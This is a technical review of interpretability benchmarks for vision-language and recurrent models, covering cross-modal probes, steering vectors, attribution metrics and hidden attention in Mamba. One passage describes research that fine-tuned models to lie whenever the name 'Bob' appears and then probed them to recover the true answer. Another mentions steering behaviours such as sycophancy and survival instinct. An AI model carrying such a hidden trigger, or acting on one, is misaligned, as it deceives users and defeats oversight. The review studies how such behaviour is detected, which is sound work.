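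### Training on text and testing on images

High probe accuracy on both the text and image versions of a task doesn't show that a model represents the answer the same way in both. A stricter test is to train the probe on one version and apply it unchanged to the other.

Karki and colleagues did this in three kinds of ViT with about a billion parameters each: CLIP, which learns from captioned images, and DINO and MAE, which learn from images alone. None of these encoders accepts text tokens, so each text input was a picture of a printed word. They trained a probe to name the object from photographs and tested it on the printed names, then did the reverse and averaged the two accuracies. The main dataset had 143 object classes with 50 photographs each.

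In CLIP, probes trained and tested on photographs began to improve about 40% of the way through the network. Probes for printed words began to improve at about 60%, and transfer between the two formats began to rise only after 90%. In DINO and MAE, both within-format probes did well by 60–70% of the depth, but transfer stayed near chance throughout. The models differed most in transfer, which a benchmark reporting only within-format accuracy would not show.

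CLIP's late transfer is not surprising, because its training brings image embeddings closer to the embeddings of their captions. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) explains that CLIP's usual comparison of images with captions treats text embeddings as linear probes. Transfer doesn't strictly require caption training, however, since a DINO model with 7 billion parameters also showed it clearly in its deep layers. That model had seen four times as many images as the smaller DINO models, so its size may not explain the transfer.

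A probe's failure to transfer from text to images is harder to interpret than its success. A linear probe computes $w\cdot x + b$. If image activations differ from text activations by a constant vector $m$, every image's score shifts by $w\cdot m$. This can push all the images to the same side of the threshold, even when $w$ separates the classes perfectly. Subtracting the average text activation from the text activations and the average image activation from the image activations corrects this and requires no labels. A benchmark should report transfer with and without this correction. If the probe works only with the correction, text and images share a direction but their activations are offset from each other.

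### Moving a task from text to images

Other transfer tests patch an activation from one modality into another and check the model's output. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025) gave VLMs five text examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals. They saved the task vector, which is the activation at the token just before the next answer. They then showed the model a picture, such as a flag, with no instructions, and patched the task vector into the same position. They tested whether the model would name the capital.

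The table shows average accuracy over six tasks, in percent. Always giving the most common answer among the examples would score 14%.

| Model | Text examples in the prompt | Text task vector patched in | Image examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18 | 32 | – |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9 | 31 | 18 |
| Idefics2 | 18 | 51 | 43 |

Patching in a single vector from text worked better on average than putting the full text examples in the prompt. With the full examples, the models often just captioned the picture or repeated the prompt. The vector still did poorly on some tasks. For naming an animal's young, it scored 62% in Idefics2 but only 18% in LLaVA-1.5 and 9% in Mantis-Fuyu, no better than always giving the most common answer. On capitals, Idefics2 did better with image examples in the prompt (71%) than with the text vector (61%).

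Task vectors from the text-only language model that each VLM was built on worked at least as well as the VLM's own, scoring 37% in LLaVA-1.5 and 52% in Idefics2. This suggests that the language model's task vectors remained largely usable after vision training. But a task vector carries an instruction, such as "name the capital", and the model still has to recognise the flag. These results therefore don't show that text and images share a representation of the flag or the country.

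### Steering images with directions from text

A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to a model's activations to strengthen a concept. In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) took such vectors from text-only language models and added them to the VLMs built on those models. For counting, they wrote 20 sentences such as "There are three apples" and subtracted the average activation of the other words from that of the number words. This "mean shift" method raised accuracy by up to 7.3 points on spatial questions and 3.3 points on counting questions from the CV-Bench dataset. Each test set had about 150 questions, so these gains are roughly 11 and 5 questions.

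A post about the same work reports larger gains on other datasets. The best result was on counting simple computer-drawn objects, where Idefics3's accuracy rose from 59.8% to 94.0%. The average gain was 7.6 points with mean shift, 6.0 with SAE features, 3.9 with the weights of a linear probe, and 1.0 with better prompts. The direction that best separates two kinds of word is evidently not the best one for changing the model's behaviour. The post doesn't compare these vectors with random ones of the same length, which would show how much of the gain depends on the concept. A vector for number words in general also can't show that "three" in text and three apples in a picture share a direction.

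In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived vectors for six emotions from stories and from pictures in three VLMs. They then added the vectors to the image tokens while the model processed an image of a face. In Qwen3-VL, an image-derived vector raised the log-probability of its own emotion by 4.96 on average and lowered the others by 1.43. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Text-derived vectors had effects similar to the image-derived ones, even though the cosine similarity between the two kinds was only 0.15 to 0.31.

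A low cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence against transfer, and a high one can be just as misleading without a baseline. Luo and colleagues found similarities of 0.89 and 0.95 between the task vectors of VLMs and their underlying language models, but even vectors for mismatched tasks had an average similarity of 0.58. Xing and colleagues subtracted the average over all six emotions, which removes much of what unrelated vectors have in common, so the same cosine can mean different things in the two studies.

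Transfer from images to text has been less reliable. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied three models that generate both text and images with the same weights. For each of eight concepts, they built one vector from 100 pairs of sentences and another from 100 pairs of edited images, then applied each vector to both text and image generation. An automated judge, whose kappa with human raters was 0.62, classified whether the output had moved towards the concept. They scored each transferred vector by its recovery, which is its effect on the other kind of output divided by the effect of the vector built for that kind.

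In the best model, UniAR, middle-layer vectors taken from text recovered 84% of the effect on images, and those taken from images recovered 74% of the effect on text. Across all three models, the vectors for object size recovered 112% of the effect when transferred from text to images but only 32% when transferred from images to text. *Through the LENS* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in LLaVA, where moving image tokens towards a text-based concept scored 1.24 and moving text tokens towards an image-based one scored 0.92.

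Recovery can be high because a model's own image vectors have a weak effect. Text vectors recovered 110% of the image vectors' effect on images in Emu3.5, compared with 84% in UniAR. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the image vectors' effect in the middle layers was 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.83 in UniAR. These figures imply that the text vectors' effect was 0.48 in Emu3.5 and 0.70 in UniAR. A benchmark should report both effects alongside the ratio.

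Steering toward left or right failed in nearly every setting, including most of those where the vector came from the same kind of output it was used to steer. This may be partly because of how Zeng and colleagues built and applied the vectors. They averaged over all the image tokens to make each vector, then added it equally to every generated token. That suits changes to a whole scene, such as making it happier or dirtier, but it gives the model little information about which side an object should be on. A benchmark could test this explanation by steering only the tokens on one side of the image.

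## Scoring input attributions on images, on text and on both together

Input attribution is the easiest of the three families of method to score in the same way on text and images. An experimenter can remove words or image patches from the input of almost any model, rerun the model, and check whether removing the highly ranked ones changes the output most. Researchers first did this on images and text separately, and more recently on both together in VLMs, where the scores are harder to interpret.

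### Six methods on photographs and film reviews

*M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) scored six attribution methods on nine image classifiers, four of them ViTs, and on five text classifiers related to BERT. The images came from ImageNet, and the texts were film reviews that the models labelled as positive or negative.

The simplest of their five metrics masks features from the highest-ranked to the lowest and averages the fall in the predicted class's probability. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, a random ranking scored 0.60. Grad-CAM, which weights a late layer's feature maps by their gradients, scored 0.63. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, scored 0.71. Most of the fall apparently comes from damage to the photograph, regardless of which parts are masked.

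A second metric corrects for this by also masking in the opposite order and taking the difference:

$$\mathrm{ABPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{lowest first}}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}_{\text{highest first}}\big)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the class probability and $x^{(k)}$ is the input with $k$ features masked. With the correction, the random ranking scored 0.01, Grad-CAM 0.42 and integrated gradients 0.38. This separated both methods from the random ranking but reversed the order of the two methods. Across all combinations of model and method, the correlation between the two metrics was only 0.29.

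The other metrics compare an explanation with the average explanation from several models, compare it with the effects of random masking, or check whether it highlights a patch that was painted on the image to control the label. On ResNet-50, all three methods scored at least 0.998 on the painted-patch test, so it couldn't rank them.

Li and colleagues standardised the metrics within each model and added them up. Averaging these totals over the transformers shows how the methods' rankings differed between images and text.

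| Method | Four ViTs | Five text transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional explanations, two versions | 3.1 and 2.9 | 0.7 and 1.0 |
| SmoothGrad | −1.0 | −4.2 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.7 | 1.1 |
| Generic attribution | −3.3 | 0.1 |

Only the order of the methods within each column is meaningful, because the text totals also include a sixth method, LIME, and appear to use fewer metrics. Integrated gradients ranks first among these methods on text but below most of them on images. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, is far behind on text, perhaps because the right amount of noise is hard to choose for word embeddings. Bidirectional explanations, a method designed for transformers, does fairly well on both.

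LIME has a slightly higher text average (1.3) than any of these, but it has an unfair advantage because it masks inputs and measures how the output changes, as two of the metrics do.

### Seventeen methods and twenty metrics

A larger benchmark called LATEC covers images, 3D volumes such as organ scans, and point clouds, but not text. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) used it in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* to score 17 methods with 20 metrics for faithfulness, stability and simplicity. For several methods, including DeepLIFT and occlusion, the metrics agreed on the method's rank significantly better than chance in only about 27% of cases.

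Attention methods had some of the largest disagreements. The table shows how attention rollout, explained below, ranked for faithfulness under three of the metrics.

| Metric | Images, 17 methods | Volumes, 17 methods | Point clouds, 14 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 3rd | 2nd | 13th |
| Deletion | 7th | 6th | 12th |
| ROAD, which fills the gaps by interpolation | 2nd | 17th | 1st |

Someone who used only insertion to choose a method for volumes would pick rollout, which ranks last under ROAD. Rollout works only on transformers, so it was ranked on fewer models than most other methods, which may add to the spread in its ranks.

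Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually carried over to other datasets and architectures but changed substantially between data types. They recommend Expected Gradients, a relative of integrated gradients, as a first choice, although its average faithfulness rank on point clouds was only 8th of 14. They consider it infeasible to include language in a comparison of this size because text has its own methods and metrics, though Li and colleagues had already done so in a much smaller one.

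### How the attention methods work

Attention rollout follows information through the network by multiplying attention matrices. For each layer $\ell$, it averages the weights over heads to get $\bar A_\ell$ and mixes in the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual stream carrying each position's state forward:

$$\tilde A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar A_\ell + I\right) \qquad\qquad R = \tilde A_L\cdots\tilde A_2\,\tilde A_1$$

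The last prompt token's row of $R$ gives a score for every word and image token. Suppose a two-layer model receives an image with a patch showing a banana. In layer 1, the word "bananas" gives the patch 0.8 of its attention. In layer 2, the last token gives "bananas" 0.6 of its attention, but it never attends to the patch directly. The patch still gets a score of $0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$, because the halved weights multiply along the route through "bananas".

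Rollout does not depend on the answer, so it gives the same map for "three" as for "two". It also leaves out the value vectors and the MLP blocks.

Gradient-weighted rollout makes the map depend on the answer. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen answer's logit with respect to that weight, keeps only positive products, and averages over heads $h$:

$$\hat A_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_h\left[\left(\nabla A_\ell^h \odot A_\ell^h\right)^{+}\right] \qquad\qquad R \leftarrow R + \hat A_\ell R$$

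$R$ starts as the identity matrix, and the update runs from the first layer to the last. Li and colleagues' "generic attribution" comes from the same original work.

AttnLRP belongs to a family called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the answer's logit and passes it backwards through the network, sharing it out at each step. In a linear layer, an input with activation $a_i$ and weight $w_{ij}$ gets

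$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{m} a_{m} w_{mj}}\,r_j$$

so inputs that contributed more to an output $j$ get more of its relevance $r_j$. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the weights and the values, and AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between them. It therefore uses the values and the MLP blocks as well as the attention weights. The two rollout methods can't run unchanged on models like Mamba.

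### Insertion and deletion when the text also matters

For a VLM with image $I$ and text $T$, let $f$ be the probability of the answer the model originally gave. Let $I_k$ be the share $k$ of patches that a method ranks highest, and let $I_\varnothing$ be a heavily blurred image. The two scores are the areas under the deletion and insertion curves:

$$\mathrm{Del} = \int_0^1 f(I\setminus I_k,\,T)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \int_0^1 f(I_\varnothing\cup I_k,\,T)\,dk$$

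A good ranking makes confidence fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, so low Del and high Ins are best. Researchers often report Ins minus Del, which is another form of ABPC because adding the highest-ranked patches first produces the same images as removing the lowest-ranked patches first. The text version removes words and leaves the image unchanged.

Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, describe a case where deletion and insertion scores fail. Suppose the model could answer with full confidence from the image alone or from the text alone. Deleting patches then never lowers $f$, so Del is 1, the worst possible score, even for a perfect explanation. Inserting them never raises $f$, so Ins is also 1, a perfect score, even for a random explanation.

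Ky and colleagues conclude that the curves penalise faithful explanations. On a fully redundant item, this is true of the absolute deletion score, but every ranking gets the same score, and Ins minus Del is zero for all of them. Such items therefore shrink the average differences between methods without changing their order.

Their example is also questionable. They asked a VLM "Is there a tennis racket?" and deleted patches in the order given by a human-drawn box around the racket. The model's confidence hardly fell, which they attribute to the metric. But the box marks the racket's location, which may not be what the model used. Lan and colleagues' results suggest that it might have relied on the tennis court instead. If so, the flat curve is correct and the box is an unfaithful explanation.

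Image-only curves are easier to justify for captions, where a prompt like "Describe this image" gives almost no information about the answer. *Saliency-R1* (2026) uses them on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with data that include captioned photographs. It also rescales each score so that a blank image counts as 0 and the full image as 1. Items where the image has no effect are easy to spot, because the blank and full images have the same score before rescaling.

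### Do image and text rankings agree?

Ky and colleagues compared eight attribution methods and a random baseline on LLaVA-1.5 7B, Qwen2.5-VL 3B and a 2-billion-parameter InternVL model. They call the last model InternVL-3.5 but list an InternVL2 checkpoint. They took questions from RePOPE (a corrected version of POPE), CV-Bench and MMStar, all chosen to limit guessing from the text. They ranked the methods by Ins minus Del separately for patches and words, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

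Tau was −0.06 overall, 0.22 on RePOPE and 0.50 on MMStar. Nine methods make 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.50 means 27 pairs were in the same order and 9 were in opposite orders. With so few methods, even a tau of 0.50 has a p-value of 0.08. Ky and colleagues call the result an evaluation collapse.

The overall figure is hard to reconcile with the published scores. Averaging those scores over the three models reproduces the values for RePOPE and MMStar exactly and gives 0.39 for CV-Bench, so agreement is positive on all three datasets. Averaging the scores over the datasets as well, with equal weight, gives 0.44. Weights that roughly reproduce the benchmark's overall synergy scores still give a positive value, about 0.2. Ky and colleagues may have combined the items differently, perhaps by average rank, but the overall figure suggests more disagreement than most of their data do.

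Redundancy may not be the main cause either. On Qwen2.5-VL, every method's average image score was between −0.005 and 0.008, no better than random. Yet removing patches did change the answers, because the random baseline's scores varied about as much between items on Qwen as on the other two models. If the image made no difference, scores on individual items should also be close to zero. A mismatch between the order of the scores and the order of the patches would produce this pattern, though the published numbers aren't enough to confirm it.

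*AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) recommends a check that reveals a second oddity in Ky and colleagues' text results. A random ranking should score zero on average, because adding features in random order and removing them in random order leave equally random subsets. The random baseline is within 0.05 of zero in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, but it is −0.63 for LLaVA-1.5 on RePOPE.

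One possible cause is a random seed that resets for every item. RePOPE's questions share a template and LLaVA-1.5 turns every image into the same number of tokens, so each question could have received nearly the same "random" order. Whatever the cause, that cell strongly affects the RePOPE text ranking.

### A score for the interaction

Ky and colleagues propose measuring how the image and text work together. Let $T_k$ be the highest-ranked share $k$ of the words. Take the change in confidence from removing $I_k$ and $T_k$ together, and subtract the changes from removing each one alone. After cancelling terms, this gives

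$$S_{\text{del}}(k) = f(I\setminus I_k,\,T\setminus T_k) - f(I\setminus I_k,\,T) - f(I,\,T\setminus T_k) + f(I,T)$$

Game theorists call this quantity a Harsanyi dividend. A matching score, $S_{\text{ins}}$, is computed as the top-ranked parts are added back to a blurred image and a masked question. The final synergy score is the average of the areas under the two curves.

Suppose a method correctly finds the decisive fact in the image and the decisive fact in the text. The table shows the scores after the method removes or adds these facts.

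| What the model needs | Removing the facts | Adding the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts | 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |
| Either fact | 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
| Only the image fact | 0 − 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 |

If the model needs both facts, removing either one does as much damage as removing both, so adding the separate effects counts that damage twice and the score is positive. If either fact is enough, only removing both does damage, so the score is negative.

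The synergy score therefore still penalises a faithful explanation on redundant items, and more severely than the old metrics did. Compare a method that ranks both facts first with one that ranks them halfway down. When both facts are needed, they score 1 and 0.5. When either is enough, they score −1 and −0.5, so the worse method wins. If a share $s$ of the items needs both facts and a share $r$ needs either, the better method's average lead is

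$$0.5\,(s - r)$$

It scores better only if the first kind of item is more common. All the averages Ky and colleagues report are positive, which suggests the first kind was more common in their data. But anyone building a new benchmark would have to check this before trusting the ranking.

On 200 items, the score had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the Shapley Interaction Index, an established measure that averages the same kind of difference over many contexts. The score took 11 seconds per item to compute, compared with 281 for the index. This is good evidence that the score approximates the index, but the index is also negative for redundant evidence, so the validation doesn't address that problem.

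A safer design would score the two kinds of item separately. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) partly does this by giving pairs of image and text features one score for synergy and another for redundancy. It tests these scores by masking the pairs. A benchmark could also sort its items in advance by running the model on the full input, without the image facts, without the text facts, and without either.

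### What deleting the question does

In their tests, Ky and colleagues replace the question's words with padding tokens and leave the surrounding template in place. Removing "scarfs" from "How many scarfs are in the image?" changes the model's task rather than taking away evidence about scarfs.

A high synergy score can be easy to get on visual questions. The question specifies what to find and the image contains it, so removing either one almost always lowers the model's confidence in its original answer. The score then mostly reflects the link between an instruction and the evidence it refers to, which matters but is different from combining a fact in the text with a fact in the image.

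It also makes the fully redundant case rare. A model can sometimes answer a question from its text alone, but it usually can't answer a deleted question from the image. Redundancy in these datasets should therefore mostly mean that the text is sufficient and the image is unnecessary. The synergy score for such an item is about zero for every method, which is uninformative but harmless. Yes/no questions may be an exception, because a model that answers "yes" by default may keep doing so without the question.

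A benchmark built from matched tasks could delete only facts and leave the question intact. For example, the image could show three apples, the text could say that each costs two pounds, and the question could ask for the total price, which requires both facts. To make the image and text redundant, the text could instead say that there are three apples, and the question could ask how many there are.

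### Which methods lead, and by how much

AttnLRP had the highest synergy score, at 0.102, followed by rollout at 0.101 and gradient-weighted rollout at 0.099. The two methods designed for VLMs, TAM and LLaVA-CAM, both scored 0.081, and random attribution scored 0.073. Random attribution scores this high because any order eventually removes the important patches and words. The standard deviations were 0.10 to 0.14, larger than most of the scores.

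Those standard deviations show how much the items differ from one another, not how uncertain the averages are. To handle the variation, Ky and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{method}} + u_{\text{item}} + v_{\text{VLM}} + w_{\text{dataset}} + \text{noise}$$

The $u$, $v$ and $w$ terms account for the difficulty of each item, VLM and dataset, so $\beta_{\text{method}}$ measures the method's advantage over random. It was 0.029 for AttnLRP, 0.028 for rollout and 0.008 for both TAM and LLaVA-CAM. These values equal the differences between the raw averages, as expected when every method runs on the same items, so the model adds standard errors but doesn't change the estimates. The standard errors for single datasets are 0.001 to 0.002, which is small enough to distinguish the attention methods from random but not AttnLRP from rollout.

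The formula also assumes that a method has the same advantage on every VLM, which the published scores don't support. The table gives each method's lead over random, averaged over the three datasets.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.5 | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.060 |
| Rollout | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.068 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.003 | 0.019 | 0.073 |
| Input × gradient | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
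| Integrated gradients | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.033 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| TAM | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.013 |

About two-thirds of AttnLRP's overall lead comes from InternVL. On Qwen2.5-VL, rollout falls behind Grad-CAM, and gradient-weighted rollout falls behind both of the VLM-specific methods. The standard errors measure the precision of averages over thousands of questions on these three VLMs, so they give little indication of how the methods would score on a fourth.

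Implementation may affect the results as much as the choice of method. Ky and colleagues rewrote or heavily adapted every method except TAM. AttnLRP's developers recommend a rule for ViT layers, but Ky and colleagues left it out because it caused numerical errors. They also ran integrated gradients with only five steps. On two of the three datasets, they used TAM and LLaVA-CAM to explain answers such as "B". The two methods may be poorly suited to such answers if they work by linking a generated word to the part of the image it names.

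Ky and colleagues suggest that the VLM-specific methods score badly because they highlight eye-catching objects. In one example, both methods marked a bright red mat when the question was about scarves. The researchers write in the appendix that these methods often rank well when only image patches are deleted, but their tables mostly show the opposite. On RePOPE, both methods had negative image scores in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL, so the patches they ranked lowest mattered more than those they ranked highest. The maps seem to have ranked image patches poorly even without considering interactions with the text.

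### Ranking patches and words in one list

Scoring patches and words separately does not measure how important a patch is relative to a word. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, ranked both in one list and found that existing methods gave most of the top places to text. When Qwen3-VL correctly counted two dogs, two of the methods had no image patches in their top ten, and many of those places went to option letters and punctuation.

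Their own method, VTRACE, rescales the image scores to correct this. Let $D_I$ and $D_T$ be the fall in the log-probability of the response when they mask the whole image or the whole text prompt, and $D_{IT}$ the fall when they mask both. The image's share of the credit is based on

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T\right)$$

and the text's on the same formula with $I$ and $T$ swapped. These are Shapley values, which handle redundancy better than either deletion or synergy. If the image and text are each sufficient, $D_I$ and $D_T$ are zero, and each side gets half of $D_{IT}$. If both are necessary, all three falls are equal and each side again gets half. The formula can't tell the two cases apart, but it doesn't punish a method for either.

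VTRACE also follows every route from an input through the words of the model's written reasoning to its answer. In one example, direct attribution ranked a police officer's cap 164th of 176 patches. Following the single strongest route raised it to 51st, and adding up all the routes raised it to 2nd.

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six visual reasoning datasets, scoring the model's whole response instead of a one-word answer. The table shows averages over the datasets for Qwen3-VL-8B.

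| Method | Patches only, insertion | Patches only, deletion | Patches and words, insertion | Patches and words, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| AttnLRP | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| VTRACE | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

With patches only, rollout scores better than AttnLRP on insertion for three of the six datasets, while AttnLRP scores better on deletion for all six. When patches and words are combined in one list, AttnLRP scores better on both measures for every dataset. On images alone, AttnLRP also beats rollout on every dataset when the deletion score is subtracted from the insertion score. In Ky and colleagues' image scores, rollout beats AttnLRP on every dataset for LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL. This reversal could be due to the missing AttnLRP rule, the different VLMs or the longer responses.

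VTRACE probably does lead on this test, although its developers ran the comparison. Most of the lead comes from following the indirect routes. Without them, joint insertion fell from 0.610 to 0.470, whereas removing the rescaling lowered it only to 0.602. The rescaling also has a built-in advantage because it uses changes in response likelihood under masking, which the test measures.

### Three proposed requirements

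*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) argues that researchers should stop explaining each input type in isolation and sets out three requirements for explanations of multimodal models.

- **Modality influence.** If blanking the image changes the output by $\Delta f$, the image explanation must change by at least $\alpha\,\Delta f - \beta$, for some constants $\alpha > 0$ and $\beta \geq 0$.
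- **Synergistic faithfulness.** Keeping only the highlighted parts of one input should preserve the output, and removing them should change it substantially.
- **Unified stability.** Small changes to the image or text that don't alter its meaning should change the explanations only slightly.

The first requirement sets only a lower limit on how much the explanation changes. Agarwal intends it to detect explanations that credit an image the model ignored, but when $\Delta f$ is zero, any change in the explanation satisfies the inequality, even if the method produces wildly different maps each time. Detecting such explanations would also require an upper limit.

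The second has the same name as Ky and colleagues' score but is a different test. It changes one input while leaving the others intact, so it has the redundancy problem that their score was meant to solve. If the text is sufficient by itself, removing the highlighted image patches doesn't change the model's output, so a correct explanation fails the test.

The stability requirement is useful if the benchmark also tests faithfulness, since a method that always returned the same map would be perfectly stable. In Agarwal's example, a tiny change to a photograph of a dog left the model's caption the same but moved the concept "memes" above "puppy" in the explanation.

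Rollout, which uses only attention weights, came close to the top of Ky and colleagues' benchmark, despite the familiar objection, which Agarwal also repeats, that attention weights don't show what decides the answer. A rough estimate of where information flows can apparently still rank inputs better than the gradient methods Ky and colleagues tried, at least as they implemented them.

Agarwal called for benchmarks with a known correct explanation, which could test such claims more directly. Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026), including Agarwal, have since built one in *GridVQA-X*. They trained one model to use spatial relations and another to rely on a shortcut, and report that widely used multimodal methods couldn't distinguish between the two models.

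### What replaces the missing input

Every test in this section must replace the features it removes. A black square may cause errors because the model wasn't trained on images containing one, while a smooth fill can leave enough detail to reveal what was there. Hsieh and colleagues measured how much this choice matters by scoring the same explanations with three replacements: zeros, interpolation from neighbouring values, and their own method, AIM.

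AIM makes an adversarial copy of the input by changing its values slightly in whatever direction raises the model's error. It replaces the features to be disabled with their values from this copy. The changes are just large enough that replacing every feature brings accuracy down to about chance.

The tests covered images and several kinds of feature from audio and from recordings of brain activity, six categories in all. In every category, the method that scored best with AIM differed from the one that scored best with either of the other two replacements, zeros and interpolation. Those two gave the same best method in four categories. For images, Grad-CAM scored best with both, while a smoothed variant of it scored best with AIM.

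Hsieh and colleagues report that random rankings generally scored closer to zero under AIM. The order of the methods was also more consistent under AIM, whether they masked the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked features first. AIM was the most consistent in 30 of 48 settings overall, but in only 5 of 9 for images, compared with 4 for interpolation. It may also unfairly favour gradient-based methods, because it chooses its changes using the model's gradients. Hsieh and colleagues didn't test AIM on transformers or language models.

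*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that besides the choice of replacement, scores depend on the size of the masked regions and on whether the experimenter tracks the predicted class or the correct one. For ViTs, it recommends blocking attention to the masked patches instead of replacing their pixels.

Blocking attention would also suit comparisons between text and images, because the same operation can hide a word or a patch without a filler. Ky and colleagues replaced deleted words with padding and deleted patches with a blur that kept the overall colours, so the two kinds of deletion differed in severity. For an adapter VLM, the experimenter would have to block attention in the image encoder as well as the decoder, because the encoder spreads each patch's information to other image tokens before the decoder receives them.

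## Models without standard attention

An interpretability method may score worse on a ViT than on a language model because of the images or because of the architecture. Recurrent models such as Mamba help separate these explanations, because researchers have trained Mamba models on both text and images.

A transformer layer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token. A recurrent layer instead keeps a state of fixed size and updates it at each token. For one channel (one dimension of the hidden vector), a Mamba layer computes

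$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t \qquad\qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

where $x_t$ is the input at token $t$, $h_t$ is the state and $y_t$ is the output. $A_t$ controls how much of the old state survives, $B_t$ how strongly the new token enters, and $C_t$ what the layer reads out. Mamba computes all three from the input, so it can keep some tokens and forget others. RWKV, another recurrent language model, uses a form of linear attention, which also works by updating a state.

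Both models still add each layer's output to a residual stream, but they have no attention weights to read. The state is a new place to intervene. When a transformer counts bananas in a list, the question tokens can look back at each word separately. In Mamba, everything they learn about the list has to pass through the layers' states and a short convolution over the last few tokens. Swapping all of these between the list and the question must therefore produce the donor's answer, which makes it a good test of the code. Swapping one layer's state shows how much that layer carries forward. (This doesn't work in vision models that scan the image in both directions.)

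### The first transfer tests

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three interpretability methods developed for transformers on recurrent language models. They didn't test circuit methods or use images.

The first method steered models with the average difference in activations between answers that showed a behaviour and answers that didn't. The seven behaviours included sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct. Mamba 2.8B was compared with BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same data, and RWKV-v5 7B with Llama-2-7B-chat. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM. RWKV also responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours, though more consistently across layers.

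This is weak evidence that recurrent models are harder to steer. Paulo and colleagues didn't give the steering vectors equal lengths, because activations differ in size between models. The same multiplier can therefore push one model harder than another. They also reported the best layer for each multiplier.

They then computed the same average difference for the recurrent state and added that instead. State steering worked in both Mamba and RWKV. Combining it with ordinary steering helped slightly, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects, perhaps because changing the activations already changes the state. In one example, a single addition to RWKV's state just before its reply made the model tell a story in French.

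The second method was the tuned lens, which improves on the logit lens by applying a trained linear map at each layer before reading out a prediction. As in transformers, it predicted the next token better than the logit lens did at every layer, and its predictions improved with depth. Mamba's early-layer predictions were worse than those of the other models. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to weight sharing, which is unrelated to recurrence. They explain that Mamba uses the same matrix to read tokens in and write them out, so an early readout returns the input token.

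For the third test, they fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to answer wrongly whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, which the models answered truthfully, and tested whether the probes could find the right answer to hard "Bob" questions. The table shows the average AUC over 11 tasks.

| Probe | Mamba | BTLM |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
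| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The main text of the paper gives BTLM a score of 0.52 on contrast pairs, which would put it far behind Mamba, but the 11 task scores in the appendix average 0.71. The 0.52 is the score for the last task, so it was probably copied from the wrong column. With the corrected average, Mamba's lead is small and uneven across tasks. For ordinary logistic regression, nearly half of the lead comes from multiplication, where Mamba scored 0.83 and BTLM scored 0.48. A detector that used probe outputs to flag "Bob" questions as anomalous worked slightly worse in Mamba.

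The simplest probe ranked first in both models, which is modest evidence that the ranking of probes carries over, in addition to the ability to run them.

### Deriving attention weights from the state

Mamba has no attention matrix, but one can be calculated. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, start with an empty state and write out the updates. After two tokens,

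$$y_2 = C_2 A_2 B_1 x_1 + C_2 B_2 x_2$$

Continuing in the same way gives the output at any token $i$ as a weighted sum of the inputs up to that point:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,x_j \qquad\qquad \alpha_{ij} = C_i\left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} A_k\right)B_j$$

The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ acts as the attention from token $i$ to token $j$. Suppose the state is a single number, $B$ and $C$ are always 1, and $A$ is 0.5. A token three steps back then has a weight of $0.5^3 = 0.125$. If any token after $j$, up to and including $i$, sets $A$ to 0, the weight is 0 because this erases everything earlier from the state.

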